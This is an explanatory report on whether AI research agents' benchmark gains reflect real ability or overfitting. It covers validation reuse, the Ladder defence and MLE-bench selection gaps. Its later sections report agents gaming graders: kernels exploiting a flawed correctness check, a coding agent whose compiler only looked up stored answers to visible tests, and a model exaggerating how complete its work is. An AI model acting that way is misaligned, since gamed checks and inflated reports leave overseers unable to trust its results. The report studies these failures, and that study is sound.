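# Whether AI-Driven Research Gains Reflect Real Capability or Overfitting to Benchmarks

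## What AI research agents do and what a higher score can mean

An AI research agent is a language model with tools that proposes changes, runs experiments, reads the results and decides what to try next. AI companies use these agents to write software, tune the training of small models and, increasingly, help build their next large models. Most of the evidence that agents are getting better at research comes from benchmarks, which compare systems on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Scores have risen quickly since 2025, but researchers disagree about how much of the rise comes from better research ability and how much from a closer fit to the tests.

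Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs one such test on its new models. It gives the model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3× speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×.

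The exact multiple is uncertain. In June 2026 Anthropic reported a bug in the test. It had run on virtual machines with different processors, so a model's score depended partly on which processor it got. The company re-ran the test on one fixed processor type, with roughly 30 trials per model. Opus 4's score rose from 2.99× to 3.95×, and Mythos Preview's rose from 42.42×, the figure Anthropic had published at its release, to 60.81×. The newer Claude Mythos 5 scored 69.61×. But the ratio between Mythos Preview and Opus 4 changed little, from about 14 to about 15. Hardware differences can't explain a gap that size, so models did get much better at this task.

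It is harder to say whether they got better at research. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Anthropic's staff also chose the goal, the starting code and the checks. The human figure covers one working day at most, so it doesn't show how far the same person would get in a month. The test is a good measure of skill at optimising a program when success can be measured by running time, but it involves almost no picking of questions worth asking or deciding which results to trust.

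Scores can also understate ability. In the same re-run, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 32.64×, compared with 50.67× for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that Opus 4.8 typically judged its result good enough and stopped after a single round of follow-up optimisation. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best, so the average score reflects how long a model keeps trying as well as what it can do.

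### One cycle of an agent's work

Autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a small public example of the research loop. It leaves an agent to improve a small language model overnight. The guide *karpathy/autoresearch* describes the steps. The agent edits the training script, for instance by changing the model's architecture or the number of examples it processes at once. The script then trains the model for exactly five minutes. The resulting score, in "validation bits per byte", measures how well the model predicts text it did not train on (lower is better). If the score improved, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise, it restores the old script and tries something else. The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night.

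A person picked the script, the time limit and the score, and the agent picks the edits. The time limit favours edits that speed up early learning over ones that help only after a week of training, because no run lasts that long.

Larger systems repeat the same cycle with a more elaborate harness, the code around a model that controls its search, memory, tools and checks. The harness may run several lines of work at once and record what failed. A single experiment can take hours, as on MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions. A better harness can raise the score without any change to the language model.

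### Validation scores, held-out tests and proxies

Machine-learning researchers divide their data to tell whether a model has learned or was just lucky. They use training data to adjust the model. The agent may see its scores on a validation set while it searches for a better solution. A held-out test consists of data or tasks that were not used in the search or in choosing the winner.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes the agent's work as a loop. At each step, the agent trains a candidate model on the training set, queries the validation set for feedback and uses that feedback to decide what to try next. After *T* queries, it reports its best candidate and that candidate's validation error. Researchers care about the true risk, *R(h)*, which is the average error of model *h* over the whole population of data that the validation set samples. They can't compute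 *R(h)* exactly, so they estimate it on a held-out test set. The reported error can in principle fall far below the true risk, because the agent may have tuned its candidate to the particular examples in the validation set.

*FML-bench* (2026), a study of search strategies in research agents, checks for overfitting in the version of the code that did best on the validation data. It subtracts that version's improvement on the test data from its improvement on the validation data. A positive gap suggests overfitting.

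Even a clean held-out score is only a proxy, something people measure because the thing that matters is hard to measure. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Research agents optimize their proxies unusually hard, since an agent can try a hundred edits a night to improve a single score.

Psychologists faced the same difficulty when they tried to test for things like personality. They say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this idea to language models, where "reasoning" is about as hard to observe directly as personality. One way to check a benchmark's construct validity is to see which other benchmarks rank models similarly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) did this for 56 benchmarks, including BBQ, a test of social bias. It found that models' rankings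 on BBQ accuracy track their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their rankings on other bias benchmarks, so BBQ accuracy may be measuring reasoning.

Many benchmark makers skip such checks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the benchmarks either used a contested definition of the concept they were meant to measure or didn't define it at all. A little under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured that concept.

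### The product, the agent and the organisation

The claim that "AI research is improving" can refer to three things: the product an agent makes, such as a faster training script; the agent itself, which improves when it gets a better model or harness; or the output of a research organisation that uses agents. In Anthropic's test, 52× describes a product, the rewritten code. The rise from 3× to 52× describes agents, because the task stayed the same while the models changed. Neither number measures the pace of research at Anthropic.

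Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows why the organisation can lag so far behind. If agents speed up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Suppose agents make half of a lab's work 52 times faster and leave the other half unchanged. The whole lab then becomes 1.96 times faster, and no value of *s* would take it past 2. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck of this kind as its staff pushed more code.

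Judging an organisation also takes a different sort of evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, produced the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the METR team spent 11 weeks examining performance data, computing budgets, staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

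Each of the three can contribute to the others. In recursive self-improvement, an AI agent improves the agent that carries out the next round of improvement. A faster training script could help with that, but the script alone doesn't make the agent that wrote it better at writing the next one. Anthropic defines full recursive self-improvement as a system autonomously designing and developing its own successor, and says that it has not reached that point.

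### How a score can rise without research ability

The most innocent way to get a higher score without a real improvement is to select among noisy results. Two runs of the same script rarely give exactly the same score, because training involves random choices. A finite validation set also favors some candidates by chance. If an agent tries 100 edits that have no real effect, and the scores follow a bell curve, the best will on average look about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical run. An agent that keeps every edit that sets a new record will keep about four of these useless edits. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on the bottlenecks of research agents, identifies the general fault, which is that agents use one validation set both to guide the search and to pick the final winner, and overfit more the longer the search runs.

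Anthropic's speed-up test is slightly affected by this, because each trial counts the fastest time that passed the checks. Timing noise of a few per cent would hardly matter for a speed-up of 50×, but it would matter a great deal for an agent looking for gains of half a per cent.

Agents can also engage in reward hacking, which means raising the measured score through a flaw in the grader or the proxy instead of doing the intended task. In a speed test, for example, an agent might write code that does the work only when it detects a correctness check. *AIRA_2* lists the gaming of self-reported metrics as another cause of the gap between validation and test scores. It also lists ordinary programming bugs, which can inflate a validation score without any gaming. A loop that keeps whatever scores well will keep these bugs too, and a more powerful search will only find them faster.

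Contamination, where a model's training data contains a task's answer or something close to it, is harder to judge. Entrants in the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, publish their code, so a newer model may have been trained on more good tricks than an older one. A human engineer who had read the same code would get credit for knowing the field. But if the model recalls a solution to the very task it is being tested on, its score is a poor guide to how it would do on a problem that nobody has solved.

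The last problem is a target that is too narrow. Every score is genuine, but the reader concludes too much from it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls this a failure of content validity, meaning that the test covers the part of a skill that is easy to measure and leaves out the rest. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025), give the example of the bar exam. Language models are good at answering exam questions, but that isn't what lawyers do all day.

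By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had passed the thresholds for top human performance on all but one of the company's automated research tasks, but the document reporting those results also gave Anthropic's judgment that the model did not seem close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. By September, the company had stopped running those tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists problems that the tasks had not detected: the model often states guesses as facts when it could easily check them, exaggerates how complete its work is, fails to verify important claims and ignores key instructions.

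Anthropic made this judgement itself and had an interest in the outcome, since the opposite verdict would have put the model over a threshold in the company's safety policy. The list of faults is still informative because a fixed task with an automatic grader can miss most of them.

Anthropic has since built a more realistic test, CoBench, whose scores track usefulness more closely but still imperfectly. A model gets the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood on a past date, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic expects a model that could replace its research staff to score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. It also scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, although staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work.

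### Two senses of overfitting

People use "overfitting" for all of these problems, which causes confusion. In the broad sense, overfitting to a benchmark is any gain in score that does not carry over to the work the benchmark is meant to represent. Every route above can produce such a gain. Adaptive overfitting is much narrower and refers only to score inflation caused by choosing among many candidates with the same evaluation data.

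Adaptive overfitting and a narrow target require different tests. Fresh data from the same source will expose adaptive overfitting, because a candidate that scored well by chance will lose its advantage on new examples. It won't expose a narrow target, since an agent's edit could work just as well on new text and still fail on a larger model or a longer training run. Researchers say a gain transfers when it persists on data, tasks, domains or scales that were not used to find it, and a gain can transfer in one of these ways but not another. So finding little adaptive overfitting doesn't show that agents can do research, and a failure on open-ended research doesn't show that the benchmark gains were luck.

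### The main positions

Anthropic and OpenAI say that agents already speed up their research. Anthropic concedes that large gaps remain in agents' ability to choose goals, but argues that most progress in AI is incremental, so automating the execution would be enough for gains to compound. Kapoor and colleagues and the research group Epoch AI have found that agents can do the engineering but fall short on original research. METR's results partly support both views. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report fast gains that are becoming harder to measure. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects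 to Anthropic's decision that its newest model has not crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research, and cites METR's estimate that AI research at the company is running at nearly twice its earlier pace.

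## How repeated testing on one benchmark inflates scores

Suppose a researcher tests 100 equally good models on the same 1,000 questions and publishes the highest score. Each model would get 80% right if tested on every question of the kind the benchmark samples, but its measured score depends partly on which questions are in the sample. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that luck, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.26 percentage points. The highest of 100 scores will on average be about 2.5 standard errors too high, so the winner will score about 83.2%, 3.2 points above its true accuracy. On 1,000 new questions, it would score about 80%.

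The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. The best of 10 would score 1.9 points above its true accuracy, and the best of 1,000 would score 4.1 points above. Using a larger test reduces the inflation more than testing fewer candidates does. With 10,000 questions, the standard error falls to 0.4 points, and the best of 100 would score only 1 point above its true accuracy.

These figures assume that the models make independent errors, which is rarely true. Models with similar designs and training data tend to miss the same questions, so an easy sample raises all their scores together without favoring any of them. If the scores have a correlation of ρ, the winner's inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With 1,000 questions and a correlation of 0.75, it drops from 3.2 points to 1.6. At 0.9, it is 1 point. An agent that makes small edits to one script produces highly correlated candidates,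 so its best score is less inflated.

The top-scoring model may have benefited from luck in training, which neither a larger test nor correlated errors will remove. The remedy is to train that model again, and some agents do rerun training to catch lucky results.

Real candidates also differ in quality, so the winner is usually both better and luckier than the rest. Inflation of 3 points hardly matters if an agent raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, but it could account for all of a 2-point gain.

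### When each attempt builds on the last

The arithmetic above holds if the researcher chose all 100 models before seeing any scores. A research agent looks at each score before deciding what to try next, which can inflate the best score much more. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrated this with an attack on the scoring system of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle keeps the answers to its test questions secret, but during a contest it shows each entrant a public score based on some of those answers.

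An attacker can inflate a benchmark score without a model by submitting many lists of random yes-or-no answers, keeping those that score at least 50%, and taking a majority vote of the kept lists on each question. On average, the kept lists are slightly more accurate than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages into a higher score.

In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the public score used 4,000 of the 12,000 answers. With 1,000 random lists, the luckiest list would score about 52.6% on those 4,000, but the majority vote would score about 61%. On the other 8,000, the majority vote would still score 50%, because it is guesswork. The error from testing *k* fixed candidates on *n* questions grows like √(log *k* / *n*), while an attacker who combines past scores can make it grow like √(*k* / *n*).

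Ordinary contestants sometimes do a milder version of this by hand. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, with close to 2,000 participants. The team that led the public leaderboard had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. It fell to eighth place in the final ranking, which used answers that no contestant had received feedback on.

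A benchmark can leak in this way even if its owners never release a question. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives the example of ARC Prize, a contest built on abstract visual puzzles. By 2024 its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting. With only 100 tasks, the score of a system whose true success rate is 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

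### A bound that counts descriptions

Statisticians can put a ceiling on the inflation by counting how many different models the validation data could have led to. Suppose there are *M* such models, and that someone could in principle have listed them all before seeing the validation data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model on the list has a validation error that differs from its true error by no more than

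√( ln(2*M*/δ) / (2*n*) )

Here *n* is the number of validation examples, ln is the natural logarithm and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. People usually set δ at 5%. The formula assumes that the error on each example lies between 0 and 1, as it does when answers are scored only as right or wrong.

By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that one fixed model's validation error differs from its true error by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2*n*ε²). The chance that this happens for at least one of *M* models is at most *M* times that bound. Setting this larger bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula. Because the formula holds for every model on the list at once, it also holds for the winner, however the researcher picked it.

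For the 100 models and 1,000 questions above, the bound is 6.4 points, twice the average inflation of 3.2, because it also has to cover unlucky samples and models of any accuracy. The bound rises only to 9.4 points with a million models and the same 1,000 questions, and falls to 2 points with 100 models and 10,000 questions.

The items on the list can be descriptions rather than finished models, such as short written recipes, as long as a fixed procedure turns each description into a model without looking at the validation data. This makes the bound useful for agents. An agent may try hundreds of ideas, but *M* stays manageable if everything the agent learned from the validation data fits into a short description. Each extra bit of description doubles *M*, which adds only 0.69 to the logarithm.

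### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, keeps the description short by limiting what the scoring system reveals. The organiser first chooses a step size, say 1 percentage point of error, and the system then handles each submission as follows:

1. It computes the submission's error on the hidden answers.
2. It compares that error with the best one it has released so far.
3. If the new error is lower by more than the step size, it rounds the new error to the nearest step, releases it and records it as the new best.
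4. Otherwise it repeats the old best and reveals nothing about the new submission's own score.

If the best error so far is 20%, a submission with an error of 19.5% gets the answer "20%", while one with an error of 18.7% gets "19%", which becomes the figure to beat. The released error can fall by a full percentage point only about 100 times before it reaches zero, so even thousands of submissions can produce only a limited number of different histories, and that number is *M*.

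Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's error is at most on the order of the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n* for *k* submissions, no matter how the contestant chooses them. They also proved that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log *k* / *n*), but did not close the gap between the two bounds. The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best result so far, not the score of every submission. Earlier work had shown that no efficient method can give accurate scores for every submission once their number grows much beyond *n*².

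Choosing a step size in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets its own. It compares each new submission with the best one so far, question by question, and accepts the new one only if it is better by more than one standard error of the difference. When they replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, this version gave almost the same ranking as Kaggle had, though the contest had shown little overfitting to begin with.

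*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the hidden sample is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when contestants use several accounts, the amount of hidden data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A laboratory is in much the same position when it runs many copies of an agent against one validation set and each copy tracks its own best score so far.

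An even stricter version returns only a single bit. Bertran, Roth and Wu used it on research agents in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. The agent submits a model, and the system returns 1 if the model beats the best validation score so far by any margin, and 0 otherwise. The session ends after 50 submissions or 7 improvements, whichever comes first, and the researchers have to fix both limits in advance.

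The first reply is always 1, because there is nothing to beat. The other six improvements can fall anywhere among the remaining 49 submissions, which gives about 14 million possible histories. For each history, one could work out in advance which model the agent would have produced after receiving those replies. So *M* is 1 at the first improvement and about 14 million at the seventh. With 5,000 validation examples and a 5% risk shared equally among the seven improvements, the bound is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the last.

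### Why reused benchmarks held up

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years without the Ladder mechanism, despite theoretical reasons to worry about overfitting. Arora and Zhang (2021) note in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* that the best worst-case guarantee against overfitting becomes practically useless once the number of models tested reaches the square of the number of test examples.

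In practice, the damage was much smaller. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedures as closely as they could to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had competed on for almost a decade. Models scored lower on the new images, but each point of accuracy gained on the old test set corresponded to more than one point on the new one. If later models had won by fitting quirks of the old images, their lead should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues attributed the lower scores to slightly harder images rather than overfitting.

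Bertran, Roth and Wu summarise a second study, which Roelofs led in 2019. It compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, so the Higgs team's fall was unusual.

Researchers have proposed several explanations. One is that competing models make similar errors, which shrinks the inflation, as in the example of 100 models. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use the test set only to check whether their latest model is clearly better are in effect running the Ladder by hand. Arora and Zhang propose that successful methods can be described briefly. They imagine an expert who knows the field well up to the moment the test data was created, but nothing after it. If a few words are enough to tell this expert how to build the model, the model can't contain much information about the test data.

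### Testing the explanation on research agents

A fresh copy of an AI agent remembers nothing of an earlier run, so it can be used in an experiment that would require putting a human expert to sleep for ten years. Bertran, Roth and Wu ran such an experiment to test the short-description idea directly, with Claude Opus in every role.

An "explorer" agent searched for a good model for up to several hundred rounds. It could see the training data and its validation score, but not the validation examples. Each time the explorer set a new best score, a second agent read its notes and code and compressed the method into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or parts of words). A third agent, the "reproducer", received only that prompt and the training data. It had to build the model without seeing any validation score or searching for better settings.

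The eight tasks were predicting income from census data, classifying synthetic gene data, judging the sentiment of film reviews, recognising CIFAR-10 images, recognising ImageNet images, generating images, modelling text, and predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

The explorers set 41 new bests. In 38 of them, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation result or beat it, with prompts of either length. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. The explorer's own validation and held-out scores also stayed close on all eight tasks.

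Two checks show that the prompts carried real information. With a blank prompt, reproducers did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt. The researchers also compressed one language-model recipe, with about 30 unusual settings, into progressively shorter prompts. The recipe still worked at 16 tokens but failed at 8, which left no room for settings such as the batch size.

Under the one-bit Ladder, explorers learned only whether each model was an improvement. In all eight tasks, their held-out results matched or slightly beat those of explorers that saw full scores. For the five classification tasks, the researchers could also calculate guarantees. They replaced Hoeffding's inequality with a tighter one that accounts for the smaller effect of chance when accuracy is near 100%. The margins were about 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the observed gaps between validation and held-out accuracy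 were 0 to 1.9 points.

The guarantee for the prompts is much weaker than the Ladder's. With 100,000 possible tokens, the formula gives a margin of about 20 points for a 32-token prompt and 5,000 validation examples. Bertran, Roth and Wu acknowledge that this bound is loose, because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely when real recipes come from a far smaller set. So the reproduction results are good evidence that the strategies were short, but they don't guarantee that the explorer's scores are accurate.

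To check that the test could detect overfitting, the researchers also tried to make agents overfit. They gave explorers the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy above all else. On several tasks, they also shrank the validation set (to 200 images for CIFAR-10) or added wrong labels. Of 102 new best results, 38 scored more than 10% better on validation data than on held-out data. Reproducers with 128-token prompts fell short of the explorer in all 38 cases, a sensitivity of 100%. They also fell short in 6 of the other 64, a specificity of 91%.

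That detection rate applies to a crude kind of overfitting, in which the explorers trained on the validation examples. A short recipe could not pass those examples on to an agent that lacked them. An agent that had gradually found a lucky combination of settings would be harder to catch, because the settings would fit in the recipe.

A second difficulty is that Arora and Zhang's expert must know nothing of research done since the test data appeared, and Claude has presumably learned from years of papers whose methods were tuned on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The held-out images can't reveal any inflation this caused, because the researchers made their validation and held-out sets by splitting the standard test pool in half. Results on the new test sets of Recht and colleagues suggest that such inflation is small for image recognition, but a cleaner test would use data collected after the model's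 training ended, as Bertran, Roth and Wu themselves suggest.

Agents can still overfit badly when the validation set is tiny. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of how fast agents operate a computer, gives an example. Running all 107 tasks of a benchmark is slow, so the researchers asked a coding agent to find a way to predict a model's full score from only 32 of them. The agent had results from six models, and after each attempt it saw how well its method predicted each model's score from the other five. Over 34 attempts, the average validation error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 points to 4.00.

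The agent made fewer attempts here than the 50 that Bertran, Roth and Wu allowed, so the number of attempts can't explain the failure. There are more than 10²⁷ ways to choose 32 tasks out of 107, and six models are too few to distinguish a good choice from a lucky one. With *M* that large and *n* that small, the bound offers no protection against overfitting. The study has only one held-out model, so the exact size of the failure is uncertain, but the near-zero validation error was clearly misleading.

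### Gaps between validation and test scores on MLE-bench

Most research agents work between these extremes. MLE-bench, whose tasks are past Kaggle competitions, shows what happens over a day or more of searching. The usual measure is the selection gap, which is how much better an agent would have done if it had submitted the candidate with the best test score instead of the one with the best validation score.

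In early agents, choosing by test score raised the share of runs that earned a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points, according to work by Toledo and colleagues (2025) cited in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). Those agents also got worse if they searched for too long, which looked like overfitting.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested that diagnosis on 30 competitions with Gemini 3.0 Pro. In one condition, the agents wrote their own validation code and reported their own scores, as in the earlier work. In the other, the system made one fixed split of the labelled data. The agents trained on 80%, and the system scored every candidate on a hidden 10% and used the last 10% only to choose the final submission. They measured results by percentile rank, roughly the share of human entries that the agent beat.

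With self-reported scores, the agents scored 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. With the fixed hidden split, they rose from 71.8 to 76.0 and finished within about 4 points of the best candidates they had produced. Results hardly changed whether the system selected the winner using the 10% of the data that had guided the search or the 10% that hadn't. If the agents had been fitting quirks of the first set, selecting on the second should have worked much better. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorisation of data, caused the earlier decline. They add that true overfitting could still become a problem with more computing power.

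This dispute is partly about terminology. An agent that picks a new random split for each candidate and keeps the one with the luckiest split makes the same mistake as the researcher with 100 equal models. Using the same split for every candidate removes a large source of luck. It also prevents a bug in one candidate's scoring code from producing a perfect score that no correctly scored candidate can beat. But the result does rule out the more worrying possibility that a longer search inevitably ruins a sound validation set.

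Newer agents have smaller gaps if they work consistently. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on 29 of the competitions for 24 hours each. When the harness launched a series of independent attempts and submitted the one with the best validation score, the result fell 6.8 percentile points short of the best attempt. The shortfall was 1.9 points when a single agent worked in one long session. The researchers think this is because an agent in one session reuses its validation code, which makes its scores comparable.

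Adding more agents widened the gap again. On a smaller set of 14 competitions, Brilliantov and colleagues compared the single session with several kinds of teamwork:

| Set-up | Percentile of the submission chosen | Percentile of the best submission | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one session | 66.5 | 69.3 | 2.8 |
| One agent that delegates to helpers | 63.6 | 67.4 | 3.8 |
| Three agents in parallel | 67.8 | 71.8 | 4.0 |
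| Three agents in parallel that exchange messages | 58.9 | 68.6 | 9.7 |

Three parallel agents found better solutions than one, but lost about half of the advantage when they had to choose a single solution. The margins of error on these percentiles are several points wide, so the order of the first three rows could easily change, but the last row differs more clearly from them.

The selection gap also makes agents look slightly worse at choosing submissions than they are. The "best" submission is the one with the highest test score, and the highest of many scores is partly due to luck, so no selection method could close the gap entirely.

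Measuring how misleading a validation score is requires comparing it directly with the test score, which the gap does not do. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) found that ranking agents' solutions by validation score agreed with the test results only 72.2% of the time. *FML-bench* compares agents by the absolute difference between their validation and test improvements, which shows how unreliable the validation scores were but not whether they were too high. Similar noise affects comparisons between whole agents, so small differences in rank often mean little.

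### Limits of the guarantees

All these guarantees assume that future examples come from the same source as the validation examples, which engineers can rarely count on. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database. Agents could test their work on some cases, and the researchers then scored it on hidden cases that an engineer would expect from the task description. The aircraft had to complete 34 simulated flights in varied wind and build conditions, after only a few practice flights.

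Every model did worse on the hidden cases, by 18 points on average. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on them, 54.6%. The gap was 10 to 22 points for every model shown except Gemini 4 Argon, where it was 35. When the agents forecast their own results on the hidden cases, they overestimated them by 21 points on average.

The 18 points do not measure adaptive overfitting, because only some of the hidden cases resemble the practice cases. Others differ on purpose, so a design can fail without any overfitting, simply because it was never tested in a strong crosswind. Cole and colleagues also gave each model eight attempts at every task. For the seven strongest models, picking the attempt with the highest hidden score raised the average by 14 to 18 points. Picking by practice score kept about half of that gain, so practice scores helped identify the better attempts even though they overstated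 how good those attempts were.

A Ladder can't prevent this kind of failure, because it protects only against luck in the sample. It also can't show whether the task represents research. The formula depends on the number of examples, the number of descriptions and the accepted risk, not on what the examples are. Fifty submissions to a 5,000-question spelling quiz would have the same 4.7-point guarantee as fifty attempts at designing a better language model.

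## How exploited graders and remembered answers distort scores

A larger test set makes a lucky score less likely, but it doesn't help if an agent has found a flaw in the grader. The same flaw will usually affect the extra tasks, and the agent will get the same undeserved score whenever someone repeats the test. Extra tasks don't help against contamination either if the model also saw their answers in training.

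### Fast code that doesn't speed up training

GPU kernels are small programs that run on graphics chips and each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Training a language model involves running them over and over, so a faster kernel can save a company a lot of money. Kernels also seem to suit AI research agents well. The agent rewrites a kernel, a script checks its output against a trusted version's and times both, and the agent keeps the faster one.

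But the script times the kernel on its own, with inputs chosen in advance. An agent can write a kernel that works only for inputs of the tested size. It can also lower the numerical precision of the whole program, or turn off the gradient calculations used to adjust the model during training. Each trick can shorten the measured time and leave the kernel useless for training.

In an early public case, in February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced an agent called the AI CUDA Engineer and said that the kernels it wrote often ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard operations in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Outside programmers tried the kernels within days, and one measured a threefold slowdown. Sakana then acknowledged that the agent had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which sometimes let a kernel avoid the correctness check. The company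 tightened its checks and began revising its paper. Later that year, Lange and colleagues released robust-kbench, a benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions so that fewer shortcuts work.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how often isolated speed-ups fail to carry over to full training runs. The researchers work at Weco AI, which makes research agents. They gave every kernel two scores. The agent saw only the proxy score, the kernel's speed-up in isolation. For the second score, the researchers put the finished kernel into full training runs of common kinds of model and measured whether training got any faster. They tested three models from late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) on 43 kernel tasks, with 100 rounds of search per attempt.

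In 73.8% of the attempts, the kernel got faster in isolation but training didn't, or the training run failed. Longer searches made isolated speed a less reliable proxy. The share of tasks with an isolated speed-up exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 rounds and by 57.8 after 100.

Zhao and colleagues count all of these cases as reward hacking, which is too broad. Suppose a kernel takes 2% of the training time and an agent makes it three times faster without exploiting a flaw. By Amdahl's law, the whole run speeds up by about 1.4%, and timing noise or the overhead of fitting the new kernel into the program could easily cancel that gain. The 73.8% therefore measures how poorly the isolated timing predicted the useful result, not how many kernels exploited a flaw.

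The researchers also had the agent review its own search for signs of cheating. When it did so after every improvement, the failure rate on kernels fell from 78.5% to 59.1%, but the rate on a second set of tasks, taken from programming contests, rose from 44.1% to 64.8%. These models are about a year old, and newer agents may do better. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report lower rates on the kernel test for agents that had rewritten their own code.

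### How the gap changes with task length

Zhao and colleagues applied the same two-score design to whole programs. Their benchmark has 30 tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. Hidden tests check whether the features work together. For a database, one visible test might check joining two tables and another grouping results, while a hidden test checks a query that does both. The gap is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

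Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, so the visible scores barely distinguished good programs from bad ones. The hidden scores varied widely, and weaker models had larger gaps between visible and hidden scores. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones.

The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grows by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program length. A typical run's gap may not grow that fast. Length also explains only about a fifth of the variation.

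Length may matter mainly because longer tasks contain more work that an agent can't check. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) links up to seven steps into one job. Its exploit rates also rise with the number of steps, but they jump sharply at the fifth and then level off or fall slightly. The agent can verify its own results in the first four steps. The fifth is the first that the grader judges by something the agent can't see, such as hidden data or a limit on memory use. If this explanation is right, a short task with a hidden requirement could lead an agent to exploit the grader more often than a long task that it can check as it goes.

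The most blatant exploit in Zhao and colleagues' experiments came when they asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write a C compiler. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. Its own compiler only looked up each program in that table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program discarded this compiler because its visible score was lower.

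Such deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, the agent built features that worked separately but failed in combination. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. The visible tests failed to catch the poor engineering, but the agent wasn't exploiting a flaw to avoid doing the task.

A gap between visible and hidden test scores can arise without gaming, as a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision shows. It passed 97.8% of Zhao and colleagues' visible tests and 83.3% of their hidden ones. Nearly all the failures involved faulty C programs that the compiler accepted when it should have rejected them. Its developer had never used the tests, so the compiler wasn't tuned to the visible ones, and the 14.5-point gap must come from what they left out.

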